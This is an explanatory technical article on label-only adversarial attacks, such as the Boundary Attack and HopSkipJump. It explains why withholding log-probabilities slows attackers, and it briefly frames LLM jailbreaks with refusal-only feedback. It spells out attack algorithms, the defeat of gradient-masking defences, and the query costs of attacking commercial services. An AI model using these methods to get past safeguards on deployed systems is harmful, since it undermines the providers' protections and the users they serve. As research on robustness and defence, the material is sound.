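# Attacks That See Only Labels or Refusals, and What Withholding Log-Probabilities Gains

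## What a model's reply tells an attacker

In a decision-based attack, the attacker tries to make a machine-learning model fail using only its final decisions, such as the label an image classifier gives a photo or the fact that a chatbot refused a request. The attacker never sees the probabilities behind those decisions. Companies that run models can choose whether to publish the probabilities, and hiding them looks like an easy defence. How well it works depends on how much harder the attacker's search becomes without them, and on what else the attacker can use.

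Research on these attacks developed mainly on images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photo that the neural network GoogLeNet correctly classified as a panda and changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. People cannot see the difference, but the network classified the new image as a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker chose a specific wrong label in advance, which is harder. Researchers also limit how much the altered image may differ from the original, usually measuring either the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ distance)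 or the straight-line distance between the two images ($\ell_2$).

Jailbreaks are the nearest equivalent for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for attacks in which the user tries to get around the intentions of the model's designer, typically by wording a request so that the model gives harmful content it should have declined. The altered request does not have to look like the original. However, text is made up of whole words and pieces of words, so the attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts, as one can with a pixel, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model's behaviour.

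### From logits to a label

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. Call them $z_1, \dots, z_m$. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier returns the class with the highest probability. If it returns nothing else, the user gets a hard label, which is a decision with no score.

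A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The software around the model picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. The model therefore produces a full list of log-probabilities for each token of a chatbot's reply, though most users see only the words.

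### Five levels of access

From most to least informative, an attacker may see:

1. **Weights and gradients.** The attacker has the whole model and can compute its gradient, which gives the effect on the output of a small change to each part of the input. Researchers call this white-box access. Goodfellow's panda took a single gradient step.
2. **Full scores.** The attacker sends an input and gets back the probability or logit of every class. Attacks that use such numbers are score-based. They typically estimate the gradient by changing the input a little and watching the scores move.
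3. **Top-k scores.** The interface returns scores for only the k likeliest classes or tokens. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the example of Google's Cloud Vision service, which knew several thousand labels and returned at most ten, with confidence scores that did not sum to one. For language models, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a request for the 20 likeliest tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, a facility that OpenAI does not extend to its reasoning models, going by an error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Some interfaces also offer logit bias, which lets the user add a chosen number to a token's logit. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that combines logit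 bias with the log-probability of the single likeliest token.
4. **Text.** The attacker reads the model's replies and has no parameters, gradients, logits or log-probabilities, which is the assumption in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025). A written reply can still be quite informative, since the attacker can judge how near it came to what they wanted.
5. **One bit.** The attacker learns whether a filter blocked the input, or whether a language model answered or declined (refusal-only feedback). An image classifier's top label belongs here too. It may name any of a thousand classes, but an attacker with a fixed goal gets only a yes or a no from it.

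The term "black-box" covers every level from the second down, so it gives little information about which attacks are possible. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, split it into "with logits" and "generation only". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise divides black-box attacks on classifiers into score-based and decision-based.

### Why a score helps more than a label

Take a filter that either blocks a message or lets it pass, and suppose it looks at two numerical features of the message, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its formula is logistic regression, which Goodfellow and colleagues use as their simplest case:

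$$P(\text{blocked}) = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Let the weights be $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, and let $b = -1$. The filter blocks a message when the probability exceeds one half, which happens when the logit in the brackets is above zero. The attacker starts from a blocked message with features (1.5, 1) and tries lowering each feature by 0.5.

| Input | Logit | P(blocked) | Label |
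|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1.5, 1) | 3.0 | 0.95 | blocked |
| First feature lowered (1, 1) | 2.0 | 0.88 | blocked |
| Second feature lowered (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 | blocked |

With exact probabilities, the attacker can work back to the logits and see that both changes helped, the first twice as much as the second. The attacker can also solve for all three unknowns ($w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$) from these three queries, and then calculate, with no more queries, the smallest change that gets past the filter. An attacker who sees only labels gets "blocked" three times, and learns that neither change was enough but not which was better.

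To learn anything useful from labels, the attacker has to reach the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's decision changes. In the example, it is the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 1$. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines the boundary for classifiers with many classes. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the original class. The attack succeeds when the margin is positive, and the boundary is where it equals zero. A score-based attacker can see how far the margin is from zero, while a decision-based attacker sees only its sign.

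The label-only attacker can find the boundary by repeated halving. Lowering the first feature to −0.5 gets the message through, so the crossing lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and eight more queries locate it to within 0.01. The attacker might then lower the second feature to −3, which also gets the message through, and need nine more queries to locate that crossing. The total is 19 queries, compared with three for the other attacker. The crossings are 1.5 and 3 away from the starting point, which gives the attacker the two-to-one ratio of the weights. The absolute size of the weights stays unknown, because multiplying $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ by ten would change the probabilities but not the labels.

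For a filter this simple, the extra work is small. The attacker needs nine or ten queries per feature instead of one, and only has to do this once. A neural network's boundary curves, so a slope measured at one point holds only nearby and the attacker has to keep measuring.

### Early work on spam filters

Researchers first studied this kind of feedback on spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spammer and filter as players in a game, but assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely and so had no use for queries. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that assumption. Its attacker sends messages to a test account, sees which ones the filter blocks, and looks for the fewest word changes that get a given spam message through. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median search took between 9,000 and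 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, and more than half of the searches ended within 17% of the minimum number of changes. Those figures exclude the runs, 16.3% against one type of filter and 27.6% against the other, in which the search never found a single word that changed the decision. A companion paper by Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that a spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam past it by adding up to 150 well-chosen words, while one who could send test messages needed 30. It also noted that an attacker learns very little from a message the filter always blocks, so its method first finds two messages that differ by one word, one blocked and one passed. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters for which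 either the blocked or the passed inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between two members never leaves it. It proved that if the attacker wants to minimize a weighted sum of the changes made, the number of queries needed to find a near-optimal evasion grows only polynomially with the number of features, and the attacker need not map the whole boundary. Neural networks do not divide their inputs this simply, and the first effective label-only method for large image networks was the Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017).

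### Query budgets and surrogates

An attacker's query budget is the number of requests they can send to the target, which is limited by money, time and the risk of detection. Ilyas and colleagues note that Clarifai, an image-moderation service, charged $2.40 or more per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. Chen and colleagues cite a cap of 1,800 requests a minute on Google's vision service, and add that a provider may treat a burst of near-identical queries as fraud. A flagged query is one that the target's defences mark as suspect, and an attacker who sends enough of them may be slowed down or banned.

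Ilyas and colleagues also ran one of the early direct comparisons of access levels. They attacked one ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, using randomly chosen target labels and changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. The attack success rate is the share of test images for which the attack produced the target label.

| What the attacker saw | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
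| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Removing all but one of the probabilities made the attack need about four times as many queries. Removing the last one, which left only the label, multiplied the number of queries by another 54. At Clarifai's price and Google's rate limit, the attack with full scores would cost under 30 dollars and take six or seven minutes, while the label-only attack would cost about 6,500 dollars and take about 25 hours.

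Much of that last jump comes from how this attack works without a score. It adds random noise to the current image many times, asks for the label of each noisy copy, and uses the share that keep the target label in place of the missing probability, so each estimate takes many queries. The label-only figure also rests on 100 images, against 1,000 for the other two. Better algorithms have since greatly reduced the totals. NIST says recent black-box techniques typically need under 1,000 queries, but it doesn't separate those that use scores from those that use labels. The 2018 ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many more queries an attacker needs today when scores are hidden.

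An attacker can also reduce the number of queries by using a surrogate, a model that the attacker fully controls and uses in place of the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial input on the surrogate, where gradients and scores are freely available, and then tries it on the target. This can work because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues note that one adversarial example often fools networks that have different designs and were trained on different parts of the data.

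Transferring examples from a surrogate does not always work. In their digit-recognition experiments, adversarial examples built directly on an ordinarily trained network fooled it 89.4% of the time, but examples built on a second network, which had seen adversarial examples in training, fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues add that targeted attacks transfer especially badly, while Brendel and colleagues mention work in which examples built on several surrogates at once reached success rates of up to 100% in some settings. Some attackers also need queries to build the surrogate, because they train it on the target's answers. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by taking a promising direction from the surrogate and querying the target only to check it.

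How much a provider gains by hiding scores therefore depends on how many more queries an attacker needs to reach the same success rate on the same model without the scores, and on how many of those extra queries a surrogate model can save.

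## The Boundary Attack on image classifiers, 2017

By 2017, several defences that seemed to protect neural networks from adversarial examples had only blocked the standard ways of finding them. Most attacks followed the gradient, so a defender could stop them by making the gradient vanish, without correcting any misclassifications. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) called this kind of defence gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues wanted an attack that needed neither a usable gradient nor scores from the model.

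### Defences that masked the gradient

The best-known example was defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The method divides the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

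$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defender trains one network at a high temperature $T$, such as 100, then trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first network's probabilities. The defender classifies new images with the second network at $T = 1$. Because training divides the logits by the temperature, the second network learns to make them larger by about the same factor, and they stay that large when the division stops.

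Suppose an ordinary network's top two logits differ by 4. With only those two classes, the runner-up gets a probability of 1.8%, and a small change to the image changes that probability. If distillation stretches the gap to 400, the probability falls to about $10^{-174}$, which rounds to zero at standard 32-bit precision. It stays at zero after small changes to the image, so the computed gradient of the probabilities is also zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the image.

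In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) undid this by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. With two other minor changes, this raised an existing attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 0.45% to 96.4% against a distilled network. The modified attack altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of digits. The comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network safer.

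*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) describes a second case. Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks whose units mostly operated on the flat parts of their response curves, and reported "unprecedented robustness" to attacks that take many gradient steps. Brendel and colleagues think those attacks failed because the gradients vanished. They add that a defender can also disrupt attackers who estimate the gradient from scores, for instance by building randomness into the network.

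A label-only way around such defences already existed. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attacker trains a surrogate on the labels that the target returns, then uses the surrogate's gradient. The paper reports that this fooled distilled digit classifiers at every temperature tested, although the same one-step attack failed when applied to them directly. The researchers also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. With surrogates built from 800 queries, 96% of the adversarial digits fooled the Amazon model and 89% fooled the Google one. Amazon's service returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded.

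Handwritten digits vary little, though, and Brendel and colleagues point out that nobody had shown the method working on varied photographs such as those in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Defenders could also resist surrogate attacks by training a network on adversarial examples from several other models, which had stopped almost every attack in a 2017 competition. The simplest attack that needed neither scores nor a surrogate moved away from the original image in a random direction until the label changed, but this required changes far too large to hide.

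### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model gets wrong and moves towards the original image. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be random noise, redrawn until the model gives it a different label from the original's. For a targeted attack, the starting image is any image that the model assigns to the target class.

Let $o$ be the original image, $\tilde{o}$ the current one, and $r$ the straight-line distance between them. Each round has four steps:

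1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution, and scale the whole set, $\eta$, to length $\delta r$.
2. Add $\eta$ to the current image, then pull the result back to distance $r$ from the original. This is the sideways step:

$$\tilde{o}' = o + r\,\frac{\tilde{o} + \eta - o}{\lVert \tilde{o} + \eta - o \rVert_2}$$

3. Move a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the original:

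$$\tilde{o}'' = o + (1-\epsilon)(\tilde{o}' - o)$$

4. Send the new image to the model. If the label is still wrong (or still the target class), keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the old one and draw again.

The attack clips pixel values to the valid range. It works with any yes-or-no test of success, provided the attacker can find one starting point that passes.

The message filter with the boundary $2x_1 + x_2 = 1$ gives a two-dimensional example of one round. The original message, at (1.5, 1), is blocked, and the attacker starts the round at (0, 1), which just passes and is 1.5 away. The attacker can step sideways in only two directions, one each way round the circle centred on the original message. With $\delta$ at about 0.2, one step leads to (0.03, 1.30), which the filter blocks, and the other to (0.03, 0.70), which passes. A 5% step inwards from the second point reaches (0.10,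 0.72), which also passes and is 1.425 from the original. The nearest point on the boundary is 1.34 away, so the attacker has closed almost half of the gap between 1.5 and that minimum without seeing a probability.

The example also shows why about half of the sideways steps should succeed. The current image is almost on the boundary. If the boundary is flat over the length of the step, then for each direction that crosses it, the opposite direction stays on the misclassified side, so a random direction has an even chance of keeping the wrong label. The attacker tests this by querying the sideways image before moving inwards. If far fewer than half of these images keep the wrong label, the step is long enough for the boundary's curve to matter, and the attacker reduces $\delta$. If the share is near half or above, the attacker can use a larger $\delta$. Brendel and colleagues took the idea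 from trust-region methods, which use a simple approximation of a function only within the range where it has been predicting well.

The attacker adjusts $\epsilon$ in the same way, making it smaller when too many inward steps fail and larger when too many succeed. Once the current image reaches the point on a flat boundary nearest the original, every other image at that distance or closer is correctly classified. No step can then succeed, so $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero and the search ends. On a curved boundary, the search can end at a point that is nearer the original than the boundary points around it but not the nearest overall. Ten runs on the same photo ended in two different places, at similar distances from the original.

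Both step sizes start at 0.01 in Foolbox, the authors' own software library, according to its *Decision-based attacks*. If $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.01, about 690 successful rounds would cut the distance by a factor of a thousand. Real runs take far longer because many rounds fail and $\epsilon$ has to shrink as the image gets closer to the original.

### Results against attacks that used the gradient

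Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with methods that had full access to the network, including DeepFool and the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it. Carlini and Wagner's attack runs a long gradient search for the smallest change that works. For each attack, Brendel and colleagues measured the squared distance between the altered image and the original, divided by the number of pixel values, and took the median over 250 ImageNet photos. The table gives the untargeted results for ResNet-50, a standard image network. A forward pass runs the network once on an image, which uses one query for an outside attacker. A backward pass computes a gradient and requires the weights.

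| Attack | Median squared change | Average passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 forward, 37 backward |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 forward, 16,000 backward |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 million forward |

Using only labels, the attack found smaller changes than Carlini-Wagner. Its distance, the square root of the figure in the table, was within about 15% of DeepFool's. It did a little worse than Carlini-Wagner when it had to reach a chosen label. In that test on VGG-19, another ImageNet network, its median squared change was 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, against 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for Carlini-Wagner.

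The Boundary Attack needed about 27,000 times as many passes as DeepFool and 37 times as many as Carlini-Wagner. These ratios don't measure how many more passes an attacker needs when scores are hidden, because both of the other attacks used the gradient, which provides more information than scores do. The ratio also depends heavily on which of the two is the baseline.

Most of the 1.2 million queries also went on improvements that nobody could see. A median squared change of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a typical change of 0.08 brightness levels per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so it could not even hold a change that small spread evenly over the picture. Chen and colleagues later ran the untargeted Boundary Attack on a ResNet-50 with 100 photos and recorded the median distance at much smaller budgets. Converted to brightness levels, their figures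 and the original result are:

| Queries | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 levels |
| 5,000 | 21 levels |
| 20,000 | 1.8 levels |
| About 1.2 million (original experiment) | 0.08 levels |

After 5,000 queries, the image is still visibly noisy. By 20,000, the change is under two levels, too small for most people to notice. Targeted attacks take more queries, and at 20,000 the typical change is still 27 levels. HopSkipJump, a 2019 successor, reduced the untargeted change to below two levels with 5,000 queries.

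At the Clarifai prices that Ilyas and colleagues quote, 20,000 queries would cost a little over $40, and 1.2 million would cost about $2,900. At Google's rate limit, the smaller number would take 11 minutes and the larger 11 hours, assuming the service did not block the account first. An attacker who only needs a convincing picture can stop at 20,000 queries, but a researcher measuring a model's robustness has more reason to continue, since stopping early makes the model look more robust than it is.

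### Distilled networks and two commercial services

To test the attack against masked gradients, Brendel and colleagues trained distilled networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photos (CIFAR-10). They gave the attack only the top label. For comparison, they ran Goodfellow's one-step gradient attack, which failed on both networks.

| Median squared change found by the Boundary Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
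|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Small photos | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Distillation increased the distance by 8% on digits and by about 50% on photos. The paper calls the results "fairly similar", which understates the difference on photos, though the typical change there was still less than one brightness level. The one-step attack is also a weak comparison, since Carlini and Wagner had already used gradients to break distilled networks every time. Surrogates trained on labels had also fooled distilled digit classifiers. The new result was that an attacker could fool distilled networks without using their gradients or a surrogate.

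The second test used two services run by Clarifai, one that recognised more than 500 brands and one that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. Both returned a confidence score with each name, but the researchers withheld the scores from the attack. They cropped photos to 100 by 100 pixels and looked for changes that made the service give a different name or none.

The attack worked, but most images needed larger changes than on the research networks. For a few images, including the Shell and SAP logos, the squared change was about 10⁻⁷, as on ImageNet. Most needed between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which is a typical change of 8 to 25 brightness levels. The paper describes most of the altered pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, with slightly noticeable noise in some. It shows five examples for each service but gives no success rate or query count, so the test establishes only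 that label-only attacks could work on a commercial system.

### Hiding errors and removing them

Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) had used a thought experiment to argue against hiding scores as a defense. If a classifier returns only the most likely class instead of probabilities, the gradient disappears, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes the label. But the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before, and the attacker merely has "fewer clues" about where to look. OpenAI expected attackers to find those images with a surrogate model. The Boundary Attack showed that they could do so without one, although the search took more queries than it would have with scores.

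A surrogate gives an attacker little advantage against a defence that removes a classifier's errors. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* tested digit classifiers trained on adversarial examples, using attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When training had used changes of only 0.15, attacks through the network's own gradient succeeded 10% of the time, and attacks through a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time. Training had made the network's gradient misleading but left many of its errors in place. When training had used changes of 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%, because far fewer errors remained.

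The first pattern, in which an attacker with less access does better, became a standard warning sign. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list it among the symptoms of masked gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. The stronger of the other two, a form of training on adversarial examples, left the model classifying 47% of small photos correctly under attack.

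## HopSkipJump: estimating a gradient from labels, 2019

In the Boundary Attack, the attacker learns almost nothing from a failed step. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use the failures as well. The attacker collects labels for many random points around one place on the boundary, then estimates which way the boundary faces from the pattern of successes and failures.

### One round of the attack

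The attacker starts, as in the Boundary Attack, from an image that the model gets wrong. Each round then has three steps:

1. Search for the boundary. The attacker blends the current image with the original and uses repeated halving to find where the label changes, stopping just on the misclassified side. Call this point $x_t$, where $t$ is the number of the round.
2. Estimate the gradient. The attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$, each of length one, moves a tiny distance $\delta$ from $x_t$ along each, and queries the results. Let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the attack succeeds at a point and $-1$ if it fails. The estimate is the average of the directions, each multiplied by its answer:

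$$\widetilde{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

3. Take a step. The attacker moves from $x_t$ in the estimated direction, deeper into the misclassified region. The first step tried has length $\lVert x_t - x^\star\rVert/\sqrt{t}$, where $x^\star$ is the original image. If the model classifies the new point correctly, the attacker halves the step and tries again.

The next round's search pulls the image back towards the original, and it usually meets the boundary at a closer point than before.

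The message filter from earlier, with the boundary $2x_1 + x_2 = 1$, shows how this works. The original message is at (1.5, 1) and the attacker has reached the boundary at (0, 1), which is 1.5 away. Suppose the four directions drawn are right, left, up and down. The filter blocks the points to the right and above and passes the other two, so the estimate is (−0.5, −0.5). The true gradient points along (−2, −1). The estimate has the right signs but misses the two-to-one ratio, because each answer gives only a sign. A step of length 1.5 leads to (−1.06, −0.06), and the search back towards the original crosses the boundary at (0.26, 0.49). That point is 1.345 from the original, and the nearest possible is 1.342. (The exact gradient would have led to 1.38. Here the error in the estimate happened to help.)

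Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, rounds like these converge to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but others can too, so HopSkipJump, like the Boundary Attack, may not find the nearest one. A second version limits the largest change to any pixel value and uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient estimate.

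The number of directions $B$ starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt{t}$. Each boundary search on an ImageNet photo takes about 26 queries, so 1,000 queries are enough for roughly five rounds.

### Why the estimate needs the boundary

Far inside the misclassified region, every nearby point is also misclassified. All the answers are then $+1$, so the estimate is an average of random directions and contains no information about the gradient.

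An ImageNet photo of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, and a random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A random move of length $\delta$ therefore changes the image's distance to the boundary by only about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$, or $\delta/388$, so the attacker has to start within about that distance of the boundary. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original image divided by $d$. They stop the search when the remaining interval is the same distance divided by $d^{1.5}$, which equals $\delta/\sqrt{d}$.

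At a distance of 10 from the original, $\delta$ is about 0.00007, which changes a typical pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so an attacker who has to upload them would need a larger $\delta$, which makes the estimate less accurate on a curved boundary.

Even after a careful search, the image sits slightly to one side of the boundary and the answers are uneven. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues subtract the average answer $\bar\phi$, which they call a baseline:

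$$\widehat{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)-\bar\phi\bigr)\,u_b$$

Suppose 90 of 100 points succeed and 10 fail. The average answer is 0.8, so each success now has a weight of 0.2 and each failure −1.8. Each rare answer, which is more informative to the attacker, counts nine times as much as each common one. Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the variance of the estimate once the split is uneven enough, which with 100 directions means about 55 to 45.

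Chen and colleagues suggest that a provider could use this dependence on the boundary against the attack by limiting queries near it, or by returning "unknown" when the model has low confidence, which would put a wide band of such answers between classes.

### What one-bit answers lose

To see how much the estimate would improve if the attacker could see scores, assume that the boundary is flat around $x_t$ and that $x_t$ lies exactly on it. Let $g$ be the unit vector in the true gradient direction. Each random direction $u_b$ has a component $a_b = g \cdot u_b$ along $g$ and a remainder perpendicular to $g$. In $d$ dimensions, $|a_b|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the remainder has a length of almost one.

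With labels, the attacker multiplies each $u_b$ by the sign of $a_b$. The parts along $g$ then all point the same way, and their average is the mean of $|a_b|$, which is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. The remainders point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving an average of length about $1/\sqrt{B}$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the first length divided by the length of the whole estimate:

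$$\cos_{\text{labels}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}}{\sqrt{2/(\pi d)+1/B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi d}{2B}}}$$

With exact scores, the attacker can measure $a_b$ itself, up to a constant factor, and multiply each direction by it. The parts along $g$ average to the mean of $a_b^2$, which is $1/d$. The remainders leave an average of length about $1/\sqrt{dB}$, so

$$\cos_{\text{scores}} \approx \frac{1/d}{\sqrt{1/d^2+1/(dB)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{d}{B}}}$$

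The two formulas give the same value if the label-only attacker uses $\pi/2$ (about 1.57) times as many directions. Scores help because they let the attacker give more weight to directions that lie closer to the gradient.

For an ImageNet photo and 100 directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.021 with labels and 0.026 with scores. Both estimates are almost perpendicular to the true gradient, but the cosine with 100 labels is still about eight times the 0.0026 typical of a single random direction.

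A theorem by Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, supports the label figure. They consider random directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and prove that the expected square of the cosine is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(B-1)+1\right)$$

For the same photo and 100 directions, the square root of this is again 0.021. With exact scores and perpendicular directions, the expected square would be $B/d$. The two expressions are equal when $B$ is one, because a single sign shows which way to go along that direction. Their ratio approaches 1.57 as $B$ grows.

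The label-only attacker also has to find the boundary, whereas an attacker with scores can measure the gradient anywhere. In the first round on ImageNet, the label-only attacker needs 26 queries for that search and 157 for random directions, 183 in total, to get an estimate as good as the other attacker gets from 100. This ratio of about 1.8 is much smaller than the ratio of 54 in Ilyas and colleagues' test, because HopSkipJump queries at the boundary, where a label alone is informative, instead of building a substitute for the missing score.

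The factor of 1.57 depends on several assumptions. If the boundary curves noticeably within a distance $\delta$, some labels mislead the attacker. If the service rounds its probabilities, the rounding may hide a change as small as $\delta$, and the advantage of scores shrinks. The calculation also assumes that both attackers average their answers, which is reasonable when $B$ is far below $d$. An attacker with exact scores and about as many queries as dimensions could measure each pixel value's effect separately and get the gradient exactly, as in the three-query solution of the message filter. Signs from the same $d$ perpendicular directions would give a cosine of only 0.80. Having only labels is therefore a much greater disadvantage in a small problem, or when the attacker needs an accurate gradient, than in a rough search over a large image.

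### Results on photographs

Chen and colleagues gave each attack a fixed number of queries and measured the median $\ell_2$ distance between the altered image and the original. On the small photos of CIFAR-10, against a ResNet and with no target class, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 2.6 and 13 brightness levels per pixel value. The table gives the results for ImageNet, where a distance of 1.5 corresponds to about one level per pixel value.

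| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

In the untargeted test, HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Its targeted results were much weaker. After 20,000 queries, the typical change was still about seven levels, slightly larger than in the untargeted attack after 1,000. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to the starting point, since an arbitrary photo of the target class can lead the search to a poor part of the boundary.

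On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matched the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the model's own gradient, after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, it did not match Carlini-Wagner within 25,000 queries.

Masking the gradient did little to stop HopSkipJump, as with the Boundary Attack. On a distilled digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. On a network trained with adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11% after 50,000 queries. An attack that took repeated steps along the network's own gradient did about as well, at 7.4%.

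### How later attacks cut the number of queries

An attacker can improve the cosine by reducing $d$. If the attacker draws random directions as 28-by-28 images and enlarges them to full size, the search has 2,352 dimensions instead of 150,528. With 100 labels, the estimate then has a cosine of 0.16 with the part of the gradient that such coarse images can represent. This beats the full search if that part is more than about an eighth as long as the whole gradient. QEBA, a 2020 attack, applied the idea to HopSkipJump, using low-frequency patterns among other reduced spaces. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves the search to the inputs of a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image.

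RayS, also from 2020, shrinks the search by considering only directions that change each pixel value by the same amount, either up or down. The attacker starts by raising every value, then reverses the change in large blocks of the image and later in smaller ones, keeping each reversal that brings the boundary closer.

Other attacks replace some of the sampling with geometry. If the boundary is flat, the nearest point to the original lies on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to any known boundary point in the same plane. In the message filter, the circle whose diameter joins (1.5, 1) and (0, 1) crosses the boundary again at (0.3, 0.4), which is the nearest point. One search by repeated halving along the arc finds it without estimating a gradient. An image has far more than two dimensions, so the attacker has to repeat this in one plane after another. SurFree tries planes without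 estimating a gradient, and Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) credit it in *Back in Black* with producing adversarial examples in 500 queries or fewer. Its successor, CGBA, spends some queries on estimating the gradient to pick better planes. Xu and colleagues keep the sign-based estimate but add momentum, so that each step also draws on the directions of earlier ones.

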